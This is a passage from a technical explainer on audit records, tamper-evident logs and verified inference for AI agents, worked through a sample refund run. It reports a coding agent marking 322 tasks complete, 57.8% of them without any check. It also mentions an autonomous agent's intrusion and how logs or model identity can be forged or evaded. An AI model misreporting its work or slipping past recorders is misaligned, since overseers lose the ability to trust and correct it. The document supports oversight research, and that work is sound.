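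Crash recovery has a related gap, because the server may fail after the payment company has paid but before the harness has recorded the result. The history then contains a request without an answer, and the replacement server can't determine whether to repeat it. A common remedy is to give each payment an identifier so that the payment company can detect a repeat. Faramesh's gate does something similar. When Fatmi sent it a million copies of one action from 64 processes at once, none caused a second execution.

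### Long runs

If the harness resends the whole conversation at every step, storing each prompt in full makes the recording grow roughly with the square of the number of steps. When each step adds 1,000 tokens, the last prompt in a 200-step run has 200,000 tokens, but all the prompts together have about 20 million. The recorder can store a hash of each prompt instead, because the harness rebuilds the prompts during replay and the hashes are enough to check them.

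Rhodes and Kang stored the compressed trace of an eight-event run in only 1.1 kilobytes. That figure excludes the captured tool results and documents, which they expect could make the trace 10 to 100 times larger.

Longer runs are also more likely to depend on something unrecorded. If each step independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing so, a 5-step run would avoid the problem 99.5% of the time and a 200-step run only about 82% of the time.

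Replay saves the most work on long runs. Nakajima points out that an engineer who changes a setting at step 150 of 200 can reuse the recorded results for the first 149 steps and pay for new model calls only from step 150 onward.

### Secrets in recordings

A recording complete enough for replay contains the customer's messages, address and payment details, and perhaps passwords that the harness uses. Chronicle removes secrets before saving anything and tries to preserve the structure that later tests rely on.

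Redacting a recording can change what happens in the replay. Suppose the harness refuses refunds to a card other than the one the customer paid with. If the recorder replaces both card numbers with "redacted", they look the same, and the replay allows a refund that the harness refused in the original run. Giving each card its own placeholder would preserve this comparison, but not a check that needs the actual digits.

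### Models that change or disappear

A recording of a model's outputs remains usable after the provider retires the model, but re-executing the run is no longer possible. Han measured how much can change when a provider replaces one model version with another.

In Study 1, Han gave the same 32 invented financial cases to four releases of Anthropic's Claude Opus, which came out over 185 days. Each release judged each case three times. Han compared each later release's most common verdict on each case with the first release's. The second release agreed on every case, but agreement later fell to 29 of 32 cases (0.906). All the changed verdicts were more cautious, such as "hold" instead of "buy". The third and fourth releases disagreed with the first on different cases, so an auditor can't tell from the overall rate which old decisions to re-examine.

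Providers can also withdraw the settings that make outputs more repeatable. Claude Opus 5 returns an error if a request sets the temperature to zero. Han's small local model repeated its verdicts perfectly at a temperature of zero, but with neither temperature nor seed set, an average of 83.1% of runs gave the most common verdict for their case, and only 74.4% did so in a chain of ten agents.

Keeping the same settings didn't guarantee the same result on a hosted service either. A dated release of Claude Haiku 4.5 at temperature zero gave a different verdict from its usual one in 1 of 320 runs. Han presents this as a counterexample, not an estimate of how often it happens. The study also doesn't show that Anthropic changed any release without announcing it, since the four Opus versions were openly different.

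*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) presents a method for investigating agents' failures. Because hosted models can respond differently to the same call, the method reports how often a repeated call leads to the same action instead of assuming that the call is reproducible.

Han's Study 3 shows that the problem can occur without randomness or language models. It used real applications for home-equity credit and two versions of a simple, deterministic statistical model. Han fitted the first version to 5,808 applications and the second to those plus 1,937 more, without changing the code or the five variables. Both versions scored a further 1,937 applications. The rules approved applications scoring below 0.45, denied those scoring 0.55 or more, and referred the rest to a person.

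The versions were almost equally good at separating good risks from bad ones, with scores of 0.7901 and 0.7899 on a standard measure, but they led to different decisions on 23 applications. The second version scored case 2270 only 0.0092 lower than the first (0.5488 instead of 0.5580), which changed the decision from a denial to a referral. The first version had scored all 23 applications within 0.0161 of a threshold. The choice of thresholds wasn't responsible for the effect, since Han tried 39 pairs and at least 14 decisions changed with each.

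Each version reproduced its own scores exactly, so a lender that had kept only the second could not reproduce the original denial by rerunning case 2270. A recording of the old score would let the lender replay the denial but not test the reasons for it. Han could test them because the first version still existed. Changing any one of three factors that the lender might have cited brought the score below 0.55, as the stated reasons implied. A lender can keep a small model like this one indefinitely. If a provider won't release an old model, Han advises delegating less or running a model locally.

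## What an audit record has to contain

An audit record is the evidence an operator keeps from a run so that someone can examine it later. Someone who questions a refund, such as a customer's bank or a regulator, is more likely to read this record than to replay the run. The record can leave out much of what a replay needs, but the operator has to decide what to keep before anyone asks a question.

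### Five conditions

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, start from the verdict that an auditor has to reach and work backwards to the evidence. They write the verdict as

$$V = (s, c, \nu, r, \sigma)$$

Here $s$ is the action under audit, $c$ is its context, $\nu$ indicates whether it complied with a stated policy, $r$ is the person or component responsible, and $\sigma$ is the protection of the record against alteration. Each part of the verdict depends on one condition.

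| Condition | What the auditor must be able to establish | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened | Share of relevant actions in the record, and share of the necessary fields kept for each |
| Lifecycle coverage | Which phases the run went through, including refusals, retries and approvals | Share of phases in the record, and total length of the missing ones |
| Policy checkability | Whether the action followed the rules | Share of rules that the record can settle |
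| Responsibility attribution | Who or what brought the action about | Share of actions with a complete chain back to whoever started them |
| Evidence integrity | Whether anyone has changed the record | Four levels, from no protection to digital signatures |

A run counts as auditable if every measure reaches a threshold the operator sets, so a high score on one can't make up for a low score on another. Nian and colleagues don't explain how to choose the thresholds, but they expect them to depend on the risks and the applicable rules.

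### Removing each condition from the refund trace

The refund of $100 on order 4417 is a convenient test of whether all five conditions are necessary.

**Action recoverability.** Suppose the log entry for step 4 contains only the name `pay_refund` and the time. The log still covers all five actions in the run. But if an auditor needs the name, time, arguments and result, this entry has only half of them, and the auditor can't tell how much the agent paid.

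**Lifecycle coverage.** An audit record has to include refused and failed steps as well as successful ones. Seven minutes passed between the agent's request for approval and the answer from staff member 12. If the log contained only successful steps, staff member 11 could have refused the refund in that time, and the agent could have kept asking until somebody agreed. The final payment would look the same. An auditor who finds no refusal in such a log can't tell whether none happened or the harness failed to record it. Nian and colleagues suggest marking the start and end of every phase, but treat this as an open problem.

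**Policy checkability.** Suppose the shop allowed refunds only to the card the customer had paid with. The log could describe the refund completely, including the card that received it, and cover every phase of the run. The auditor still couldn't check the rule, because the original card would appear nowhere in the trace. The order lookup returned only the price, the delivery date and any earlier refunds.

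**Responsibility attribution.** If the log includes approval A-83 but not the name of staff member 12, an auditor can confirm that the payment was approved but doesn't know whom to ask about it. Responsibility can be harder to trace when several agents work together. In an example from Nian and colleagues, one agent hands a task to another, which uses a third party's add-on to call an outside service. A log of the last call identifies the agent that made it but not the one that started the task.

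**Evidence integrity.** If the shop keeps a complete log in a database table that its staff can edit, somebody could add approval A-83 after a complaint arrives, and the log would still look genuine. Hash chains and digital signatures can make such changes detectable.

Removing any of the five conditions damages the verdict, but not every audit needs all five. The conditions follow from the five-part verdict that Nian and colleagues defined, and some questions are narrower. For example, the customer's bank needs only the payment company's ledger to find out whether the agent paid twice. The conditions also overlap, since a refusal missing from the log is both a missing phase and a missing action.

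Nian and colleagues argue that any candidate for a sixth condition either belongs under one of the five or, like privacy, limits how an operator may collect evidence. They acknowledge they have no formal proof. Their definition also doesn't specify how long the evidence must last. A log that meets every threshold today counts as auditable even if the operator deletes it next week.

### How one missing field makes a rule undecidable

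Policy checkability applies to rules that a program can check from recorded fields, such as "refunds above $50 need prior approval". A check has three possible results: the action complied with the rule, the action violated it, or the record doesn't contain enough information to tell. Nian and colleagues prove a simple proposition about the third result.

Let $F_\pi$ be the set of fields needed to check rule $\pi$, and let $S_\pi$ be the steps that could supply them. For each step $s$, let $\hat{F}(s)$ be the fields that the record preserves. The rule is decidable only if

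$$F_\pi \subseteq \bigcup_{s \in S_\pi} \hat{F}(s)$$

The condition requires every necessary field to be kept in the record of at least one relevant step. If any necessary field is missing from all of those records, the rule is undecidable. The condition doesn't depend on the size of the record, so more logging helps only if it supplies the missing field.

In the refund trace, approval A-83 appears twice, in the result of step 3 and among the arguments of step 4, so a log that kept either entry in full would contain it. But suppose the developer designed the log to hold only the order number, amount, time and payment number. The shop pays 100,000 refunds in a year, and 20,000 of them exceed $50. An auditor can't tell whether any of those 20,000 followed the approval rule, because the log would be identical whether the agent obtained approval every time or never. Also recording every prompt's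 length and every server's temperature would not help the auditor tell.

The auditor can settle the other 80,000 cases from the amount alone, however, because a refund of $30 complies with the rule whether or not anybody approved it. The proposition assigns each rule one fixed set of necessary fields, which is too strict for rules with exceptions like this one.

It also works in only one direction. If the log contains an approval for one refund but not for another, the approval field exists, but the second refund may be undecidable. An empty field is also ambiguous unless the harness always writes "none" when there was no approval.

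Some rules cannot be checked mechanically, even with a complete record. For example, whether the agent misled the customer depends on what its message meant. Nian and colleagues limit their framework to rules that a program can check.

Before the agent starts work, designers should therefore list the fields each rule needs. For the approval rule, these would include who gave the approval, when, and for which order and amount. If the field contained only "approved: yes", the agent could obtain approval for $60 and then pay $100.

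In *Reliable Before Profitable*, Mao, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of substitution in QuantHarness, their harness for agents that write trading strategies. In 14 cases, they made a small change to a strategy's code after a reviewing model had approved the strategy. The harness stopped all 14 when it compared the code's hash with that of the approved version. With the comparison switched off, it accepted all 14 under the old approval.

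### Finding the evidence again

An auditor also has to find the right fields, which is easy in a run with five steps but harder in one with 200. Mao and colleagues gave a language model 44 run records from this test in three versions. In the organised version, the files had descriptive names, links to related files and an index by purpose. The unorganised version had the same files with numbers instead of names and no index. The third version had only the final files.

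The auditing model could make up to twelve tool calls per record to find specified evidence and return its exact location and hash. A replay then reran the tests on the approved strategy and determined whether the harness should have accepted it. The replay used the reviewing model's saved decision instead of running the model again.

| Version of the record | Evidence found | Successful replays |
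|---|---|---|
| Organised | 100% | 44 of 44 |
| Same files, unorganised | 43.2% | 0 of 44 |
| Final files only | 27.6% | 0 of 44 |

The first two rows differ sharply, but the organised version also came with a better search tool. It could return several kinds of evidence in one call, while the auditing model had to look for each kind separately in the unorganised files. This mattered because a complete audit and replay needed about 20 items and the model was limited to twelve calls. The test shows that a good index makes an audit much less work. It doesn't show that unorganised files can't support one, because nothing was missing from them and an auditor with more time could presumably have found everything.

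### How far current records fall short

Nian and colleagues scanned the code of six prominent open-source projects with a program called Agent Audit to find out whether existing agents are ready for audits. The program reported 617 security problems and classed 269 as critical. About 64% of the problems concerned tools that accept input from the model without checking it. Nian and colleagues argue that projects with such basic weaknesses are unlikely to meet the harder requirements of an audit.

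This evidence is indirect, because a payment tool that accepts a refund of any size is insecure but can still log every refund perfectly. It is also unclear how many of the 617 problems are real, since only 134 were in the scanner's highest confidence tier. When Nian and colleagues ran a later version on OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, automatic sorting dismissed 615 of 680 findings as likely false alarms.

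*Soei* gives more direct evidence from 45 sessions of one developer's work with a coding agent between April and October 2026. It counts each stretch from one human prompt to the next as an episode, and the agent changed code in 893 of them. A program searched these 893 episodes for any check after the last change, such as running a test or opening the edited web page, and found none in 25.1% of them.

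The first author then examined a sample by hand. The program was right about 25 of 30 episodes that it had labelled unverified and 29 of 30 that it had labelled verified. Correcting for both kinds of error gives

$$0.251 \times 0.833 + 0.749 \times 0.033 \approx 0.234$$

The corrected estimate is therefore 23.4%, with a 95% confidence interval from 17.1% to 35.7%. Completion reports were even less reliable. The agent marked 322 to-do items complete after editing, but 186 of them (57.8%) had no check between the edit and the report.

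The estimate depends heavily on what counts as a check. An earlier version of the prototype, which recognised fewer kinds of check, labelled 42.1% of episodes unverified. Formal tests made up only 4.5% of the checks, while running the changed program accounted for 40.3%. The prototype also counts failed checks, which lowers the unverified share, and misses checks made outside the tool, which raises it. The data come from one developer, whose habits may not be typical.

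Still, a log of the agent's own status reports would have shown all 322 items as complete. An audit record needs the evidence for each claim as well as the claim. It also needs the outcome of each action. In the same sessions, 40 of 3,548 requests to edit a file failed, so a recorder that logged edits when they were requested would have listed 40 changes that never happened. A refund log with this fault could include payments that the payment company had declined.

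The relevant evidence can also be in an earlier run. When one session used a file that another had written, the median gap was 8.8 days. A simple rule that linked two sessions if one started within ten minutes of the other's end found only 6 of the 24 pairs that shared files. A note that the refund agent saved in its memory in May could explain a payment in June, but only if the record shows which run wrote the note.

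### Recording before the action

The best time to collect much of this evidence is just before an action takes effect, when the harness has the full request and can still stop the action. Nian and colleagues describe Aegis, a gate that can allow a tool call, block it or refer it to a person. Aegis records the tool, arguments, result, time and decision, and signs the record.

Over 1,000 consecutive calls, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of calls took no more than 23.1 milliseconds. A model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond, so the delay would hardly be noticeable. The delay would total about 0.04 seconds for the five calls in the refund run. Aegis also blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set and wrongly stopped 1.2% of 500 harmless calls.

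These tests show that recording can be fast, but they don't include a complete audit. Aegis identifies the component that made a call but not the whole chain of agents behind it. The tests also used a small, selected set of attacks, and the same research group built Aegis, Agent Audit and the method for recovering missing evidence.

### Recovering missing evidence

That recovery method, implicit execution tracing, uses a secret key to slightly change how each agent picks its tokens. Readers don't notice the difference, but anyone with the key can estimate which agent wrote each passage, even if only the final text survives. In tests with four to six agents, the method attributed 82% to 87% of tokens to the right agent. On a separate measure of attribution, with all agent identifiers removed, it scored only 21.5% to 24.5%, although the comparison methods scored 4.2% or less.

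The operator has to install the method before the run and control how the model samples tokens, which rules out most hosted models. The method also recovers only authorship and the order of passages. If the shop loses the log of order 4417, the method might show which agent wrote the message at step 5, but not whether staff member 12 approved the payment.

Nian and colleagues accept this limit and add that signing an old log protects it only from later changes. A false approval added in March is still false after the shop signs the log in April.

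### What law and standards require

The European Union's AI Act contains a broad duty to keep logs. *Article 12*, as published by the European Commission, requires high-risk AI systems to be technically capable of recording events automatically throughout their lifetime. High-risk uses include assessing people's creditworthiness, so the duty would apply to many lending agents but probably not to one that only pays refunds for broken lamps. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use.

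The Act doesn't specify which data most systems must record, as *Record-keeping*, a guide to Article 12, points out. Its one detailed list is for remote biometric identification systems, such as those that recognise faces at a distance. They must log the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. Article 12 doesn't apply this list to all high-risk systems, although *Record-Keeping*, a set of draft compliance notes from the company BAUER GROUP, presents it as a minimum for them.

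Article 12 also doesn't mention protection against tampering or require logs to contain enough information to check whether particular rules were followed. A lender could probably comply with its wording and still be unable to establish whether somebody approved a loan.

As of December 2026, the logging duty doesn't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it, partly because the technical standards were late. It now starts on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. Most systems already in use by then will have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. An operator that relies on this exception will need records of what changed and when.

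Article 19, reproduced in activemind.legal's *Article 19*, requires providers, the companies that supply high-risk systems, to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose. This period must be at least six months unless another law, especially one on data protection, provides otherwise. According to BAUER GROUP, organisations that use the systems must also keep logs for at least six months. Providers must keep the technical documentation for ten years, but it describes how they built the system, not what it did on a particular day.

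The 2026 regulation lets the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for the Act, order an operator to retain any data needed to assess compliance. This power covers systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, with some exceptions, and AI within very large online platforms and search engines. The office can act against an infringement for up to five years. But if an operator has lawfully deleted its logs after six months, an order in the second year can't recover them.

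Rules for vehicles are more specific about what to record. UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, requires a recorder that logs events such as activation, requests for the driver to take over, and emergency manoeuvres. Each entry must include the time, and investigators must be able to identify the software version. These records can show whether the driver or the system was in control, but not why the system braked.

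American guidance on model risk is less useful for agents because SR 26-2 excludes them. Under the earlier guidance, SR 11-7, banks were expected to document a model well enough for someone unfamiliar with it to understand how it works and its limits. Such documentation can help explain a class of decisions, but it doesn't replace evidence about the decision on one customer's loan.

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI systems, includes event logs among its controls. The standards bodies ISO and IEC also began work on ISO/IEC 24970, a standard for AI system logging. Both standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding.

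### Privacy, secrecy and the cost of storage

A complete record can expose secrets. *Soei* reports strings resembling passwords or access keys in 1,326 raw log entries from 16 of the 45 coding sessions. Only 44 of these entries were human prompts. The others were the agent's messages and the arguments it passed to tools, because the agent had repeated secrets in its own output.

Before saving anything, their prototype drops prompts, messages, commands and tool output, and replaces file names with hashes. The resulting record was 15.2 megabytes instead of 76.1, and a search of it found no secrets. But an auditor can establish from it only that some kind of check followed an edit, not what the agent changed or told the developer. A refund log filtered the same way would omit the text of the message at step 5, so nobody could use it to check whether the agent had promised the customer more money.

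The proposition about missing fields implies that deleting a field later has the same effect on an audit as never recording it. The shop can therefore weigh each field's deletion against the audit questions that depend on that field.

| What the shop removes | What the removal protects | What an auditor can no longer check |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's message and photographs | Details of the customer's home and life | Whether the evidence supported the claim of damage |
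| Card numbers | Payment details | Whether the refund went to the original card |
| Name of staff member 12 | An employee's privacy | Who approved the refund |
| Text of the fraud rules | A business secret | Whether a refusal followed those rules |

Some methods preserve part of the evidence. The harness could compare the two card numbers during the run, record that they matched, and delete them. An auditor would then have to trust that the comparison worked. The shop could replace names with hashes, but if it has only 40 employees, anyone with a staff list can hash all 40 names and find the match. Adding a random value before hashing prevents this as long as the value stays secret. Encrypting the original fields and restricting access to the key would keep them available for an audit, but wouldn't satisfy a legal duty to delete them.

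Nian and colleagues regard privacy as a reason to design records carefully, not to give up on audits. They mention selective recording, redaction and restricted access, but say they haven't established which methods preserve enough evidence.

Another problem is that the provider of a hosted model may treat its internal records as confidential. For high-risk systems, the European Union's amended rules will require the system's provider and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access needed for compliance. A shop outside these rules has to negotiate such terms itself.

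Storage is a smaller obstacle for agents that work mainly with text. Even if the record of each refund took a megabyte, 100,000 refunds a year would need only 100 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop. Cameras and other sensors on a vehicle produce far more data, so keeping all of it is much less practical.

Some fields need to be kept longer than others. The shop might delete the customer's message and photographs after six months but keep the amount, approval, policy version and payment number for several years. If the customer's bank asked about order 4417 in the seventh month, the shop could still show that staff member 12 had approved $100, but it would no longer have the photographs of the broken lamp. To avoid losing evidence in an open dispute, the shop would have to suspend deletion for that order as soon as it learned of the complaint.

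## Showing that the record is true when the operator is not trusted

The customer's bank may suspect that the shop has doctored its records of order 4417. The bank has to check whether anyone altered the record, whether anything is missing from it, and whether the stated model produced the outputs in it, and each check needs different evidence.

### Detecting later changes

With a good hash function, nobody can find a second text that has the same hash in any practical amount of time. In a hash chain, the hash of each entry also covers the hash before it:

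$$h_i = H(h_{i-1}, e_i)$$

Here $e_i$ is the $i$-th entry and $H$ is the hash function. A toy version of $H$ multiplies the previous hash (starting from 0) by 7, adds the dollar amount in the entry and keeps the last three digits. The table shows the hashes for the last three steps of the refund trace, first as recorded and then with the payment changed to $50, the most the agent may refund without approval.

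| Entry | Original hash | Hash after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Step 3: approval for $100 | 7 × 0 + 100 → 100 | 100 |
| Step 4: payment of $100 | 7 × 100 + 100 → 800 | 7 × 100 + 50 → 750 |
| Step 5: message about $100 | 7 × 800 + 100 → 700 | 7 × 750 + 100 → 350 |

If a forger changes only the amount, a verifier who recalculates the hash of step 4 gets 750 instead of the stored 800. If the forger also replaces the 800 with 750, the stored hash of step 5 no longer matches. If the forger replaces that hash too, the chain is consistent again, but it ends in 350 instead of 700.

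The toy function is easy to cheat, because changing the amount in the message to $450 would bring the last hash back to 700. Nobody knows a practical way to do this with a real function such as SHA-256, which has $2^{256}$ possible hashes.

### Rewriting the whole chain

The shop holds the entire chain, so it can change the payment, recalculate the later hashes and present the version that ends in 350. It can also delete step 5, since a chain that ends at 800 is also consistent. Like a signature on an old log, the chain doesn't help if the shop recorded a false approval in the first place.

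Digital signatures don't solve this if the shop holds the only key, because the shop could sign the new version too. A signature is a number that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. Signatures are more useful when other people hold the keys. Staff member 12 could sign approval A-83 with a key on their own phone, and the payment company could sign its confirmation of payment P-501, so the shop couldn't invent either of them alone.

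The usual remedy is a witness, a party outside the shop's control that regularly stores the number of entries and the last hash. If the witness has stored "three entries, 700", neither the rewritten chain nor the shortened one will match. *Halo-record* (Zorz, 2026) describes an open-source recorder for agents that writes a hash chain and can use such a witness. Zorz points out that a witness run by the shop would prove nothing to a customer. If the witness stores the hash on the hour, the shop still has about 50 minutes after the 10:09 payment to rewrite the entry undetected.

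To check one entry against the last hash in a chain, the bank would need every later entry, including other customers' refunds. A Merkle tree avoids this. The shop hashes the entries, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and continues until only one hash, the root, is left. With eight entries, three hashes are enough to link any entry to the root: those of its neighbour, the next pair and the other four entries. With 100,000 refunds, 17 hashes are enough, or 544 bytes with SHA-256. The bank combines them with the record of order 4417 and checks that the result matches the root the witness stored.

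A similar proof shows that today's tree still contains everything in yesterday's. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites, uses both kinds of proof. The shop could still keep two trees, showing the bank one root and the customer another, so verifiers have to compare roots or get them from the same witness.

### Detecting missing entries

A witness can't detect an action that never reached the recorder. Halo-record runs inside the agent, so an action that takes another route leaves no entry. The recorder has to be at a point that every action must pass through. For example, the shop could give the payment company's access key only to a gate that records each request before forwarding it. The agent can't pay anyone without leaving an entry, even if a customer tricks it, because it doesn't have the key. If the recorder stops working, the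 gate should refuse payments. Otherwise, an attacker could disable the recorder and then make payments that leave no entry.

The agent must also be unable to edit or delete the log. Coding agents can often run commands on the computer that stores their logs, and intruders may have the same access. Brian Kuan, who wrote Halo-record, told Zorz about an intrusion at the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, in which an autonomous agent took about 17,600 actions over five days. Investigators could recover only some of its logs.

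These measures constrain the agent but not the shop, which could keep a second access key for itself. To catch that, the bank has to compare the log with a record the shop doesn't control, such as the payment company's ledger. Every payment in the ledger should have an entry in the log. Khatchadourian found deleted tool calls in a similar way, by comparing the records with a separate log.

Refusals don't appear in the ledger. The shop could give each customer a signed receipt with their claim's number in the log, so that the customer could prove it if the claim later disappeared. But the shop could also run the agent several times on the same claim and record only a run that refused it. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), a system for proving what a model computed, makes this harder by deriving the random seed from a number that the client supplies, so running the same request again gives the same answer.

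### Whether the stated model produced the output

A complete, unaltered log can still name the wrong model. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) warns that a routing service could secretly substitute another model to save money. A provider might also quantise the weights (store them with fewer bits) or make an honest mistake. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) mentions a comparison of companies that served the open model Kimi K2. Some matched a reference version only 61% to 72% of the time on rough measures of tool calling, the part that matters most for an agent.

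A customer has few ways to check this alone. One is model equality testing, which compares samples from the service with samples from a trusted copy of the model. According to *From Models to Services* (2026), an overview of security for hosted models, this test detected a range of distortions with a median power of 77.4%, using about ten samples per prompt. The test requires the model's weights, so with a closed model the customer can only compare the service's outputs with its past outputs. The stronger methods need the provider's cooperation.

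### Running the model again exactly

If the provider uses deterministic kernels, a verifier can rerun the request and compare every byte of the output. Alves, Stephens and colleagues (2026), in *EigenAI*, built a service around this. The client's request fixes the model, software, type of GPU and seed. The provider signs a receipt containing hashes of the request and output, and publishes it with an encrypted copy of both. Anyone can dispute the output for a limited time. After a dispute, a committee of verifiers reruns the request, and the provider loses a deposit if fewer than two thirds of them report a match.

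In tests on two machines with H100 GPUs, all 10,000 runs matched exactly. No runs matched between an H100 and the older A100, so verifiers need the same type of GPU. Deterministic kernels slowed the service by 1.8%, and a full rerun is needed only when someone disputes an output.

The deposit is meant to make cheating unprofitable. If a provider gains $G$ from a false output, loses a deposit $S$ when caught, and faces a challenge with probability $\pi$, its expected gain is

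$$(1-\pi)G - \pi S$$

With a gain of $100 and a deposit of $9,900, cheating is unprofitable once the chance of a challenge exceeds 1%. This no longer holds if a single output is worth far more than the deposit. Alves and colleagues say that one honest verifier is enough to detect fraud, but the verifiers' vote still decides the verdict. If dishonest verifiers held more than a third of the votes, they could make an honest provider lose its deposit.

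In *Hawkeye*, Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026) want to let a verifier work without the same GPU. NVIDIA's GPUs multiply matrices in small blocks, and the company doesn't fully document how they add up the results. The researchers worked this out by feeding in large numbers that cancel and checking which tiny numbers remained after rounding. For 16-bit numbers, GPUs of the A100's generation add the running total and the first eight products, then the other eight, while those of the H100's generation add all sixteen at once.

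Hawkeye's simulation on an ordinary processor matched the GPU bit for bit on 100,000 random blocks, but it is slow, taking 41 to 53 seconds to multiply two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices. At that speed, the matrix products for 1,000 tokens in a model with 8 billion parameters would take roughly an hour and a half. That may be acceptable for one disputed refund, but Hawkeye doesn't yet reproduce whole models, because attention and some other operations still need the same analysis.

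### Allowing for rounding differences

Other methods allow for small differences that may appear in an honest rerun. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) compares the numbers in the model's last layer before it scores the next token. Large numbers are less sensitive to rounding, so the provider keeps only the 128 largest for every 32 tokens and compresses them into 258 bytes. The verifier processes the finished text in one pass, as in prefill, and computes its own 128 numbers. The check fails if more than 38 of the exponents differ, or if the digits differ too much where the exponents match.

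In these tests, TOPLOC distinguished honest runs from altered ones without error and by a wide margin. Honest runs on different GPUs and attention kernels had at most 28 mismatched exponents, while runs with a secretly altered prompt had at least 67 and runs with a different model had at least 125. However, Ong and colleagues expect small prompt changes and slight retraining to be harder to detect, and 8-bit numbers were difficult to tell from 16-bit ones.

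More basically, the fingerprint shows only that the model processed the text, not that it wrote it. Karvonen and colleagues point out that a provider could write anything, run the correct model over it and get a perfect score. For example, somebody could type `pay_refund(4417, $100, A-83)` by hand and get a valid fingerprint for it.

Token-DiFR also checks the choice of tokens. Its sampling adds random noise to each candidate's score and picks the highest total, which gives the same probabilities as drawing from the line between 0 and 1. A verifier with the same seed can generate the same noise. Suppose that at step 1 of the refund run, `lookup_order` scores 2.5 and receives noise of 0.2, for a total of 2.7, while `escalate_case` scores 1.35 and receives 1.3, for a total of 2.65. If the provider reports `escalate_case`, the gap from the highest total is 0.05, which could be rounding. If it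 reports `deny_request`, with a score of −1.0 and noise of 0.4, the gap is 3.3, which rounding can hardly explain.

With honest providers, over 98% of tokens matched exactly. Averaging the gaps over 300 tokens detected 4-bit quantisation almost perfectly, scoring above 0.999 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Subtler changes, such as storing the KV cache in 8 bits, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. When honest providers used different GPUs, the basic method couldn't reliably detect a small temperature change in one of the three models.

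These results concern batches of text. A single tool call may have only twenty tokens, and a quantised model will usually produce the same tokens as the original. The method is therefore good at catching a provider that regularly uses the wrong model, but it can rarely show which version wrote one short refund request. Both TOPLOC and DiFR require the verifier to have the weights, so customers of a closed model can't use them.

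### Proving the computation cryptographically

A cryptographic proof lets somebody check a computation without repeating it. Suppose a provider claims that $C$ is the product of two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices $A$ and $B$. Multiplying them takes about 69 billion multiplications. The verifier can instead choose a random list $r$ of 4,096 numbers and check that

$$A(Br) = Cr$$

This takes about 50 million multiplications, and a wrong $C$ will almost certainly fail if the verifier draws $r$ from a large enough range. Proof systems for language models use related random checks for all the model's operations. The provider first publishes a commitment to the weights, such as a Merkle root, so that it can't change them later. The verifier needs only this commitment, and in a zero-knowledge proof it learns nothing else about the weights.

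Proving has become much cheaper. According to Ong and colleagues, a 2024 system called zkLLM would have needed about 23 days to prove a reply of 2,000 tokens from a model with 13 billion parameters. In November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, which proves outputs of a far larger model. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives its overhead as 70 to 95 times. Solberg compares it with Sable, which appeared the same month:

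| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion parameters | Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters |
| What one proof covers | By default, one token after a text of up to 1,024 tokens | Every token of a reply, including sampling, in texts of up to 16,384 tokens |
| Proving time relative to running the model | 70–95 times | 41–50 times |
| Size of proof | 19 MB | 141 MB for 4,096 tokens |
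| Hides the weights | Yes | No, about 19,000 proofs would reveal them |
| Most probable token differs from the 16-bit model | 7–9% of positions | 14% of positions |

The proving times have different baselines, so they can't be used to rank the systems. Proving a 4,096-token request with Sable costs 6.4 cents. If each of the five model calls in the refund run were that long, proving them all would cost 32 cents and take just under eight minutes on one GPU. That is affordable for a $100 refund, and the shop could wait to prove anything until someone disputes the payment.

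The last row of the table shows a less obvious drawback. Both systems prove computations by an integer version of the model, because floating-point rounding is hard to express in the equations they use. The shop would have to run the integer version instead of the ordinary one, because a proof about the integer version doesn't verify the ordinary model's output.

In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) tries to avoid this by proving randomly chosen parts of the normal floating-point computation, within a tolerance. At the default settings, a provider could replace just under half of the tokens in every reply and still pass. That would be a poor guarantee for a refund decision, where one token can change the outcome. Lowering the threshold to 10% makes proving take about 6.6 times as much work.

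### Trusting the hardware

Some processors have a trusted execution environment, a protected area that even the machine's owner isn't supposed to be able to read or alter. When a program starts there, the hardware hashes it and signs the hash with a key traceable to the manufacturer, a process called attestation. If the hash matches an approved program, and that program checks the weights and signs its outputs, the verifier has evidence of which model ran. Alves and colleagues use attestation to keep customers' data private while verifiers rerun a disputed request. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes a similar use, in which only servers shown to be trustworthy can read encrypted data.

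Attestation is attractive for large models because the model runs only once and nobody has to compute a proof. However, as Song observes, the verifier relies on the chip maker's keys and firmware and on the chip's resistance to physical spying.

| Method | What the verifier needs | What the verifier still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| EigenAI | The same type of GPU, the model and the published request | Two thirds of the verifiers' deposits, the protected hardware and the store of published records |
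| Hawkeye | The weights, the inputs and the type of GPU | The simulation of the GPU |
| TOPLOC | The weights, the full text and the fingerprints | That the provider's model actually wrote the text |
| DiFR | The weights, the full text, the seed and the sampling method | The limit chosen for honest rounding differences |
| Cryptographic proof | The commitment, the request, the output and the proof | The cryptography, the proof software and the link between the commitment and the named model |
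| Attestation | The signed hash and the hash of an approved program | The chip maker and whoever approved the program |

### Checking a random sample

Most of these methods are too expensive to apply to every output, but a verifier can check a random sample. The formula for failures in testing applies here too. If a fraction $f$ of outputs is false, the probability that $k$ random checks find at least one is

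$$1-(1-f)^k$$

If 1% of outputs are false, 300 random checks have a probability of $1 - 0.99^{300} \approx 0.95$ of finding at least one. If only one refund in 100,000 is false, the same number of checks has a 0.3% chance of finding it. Random checks therefore deter habitual cheating well but give weak protection against a single fraud.

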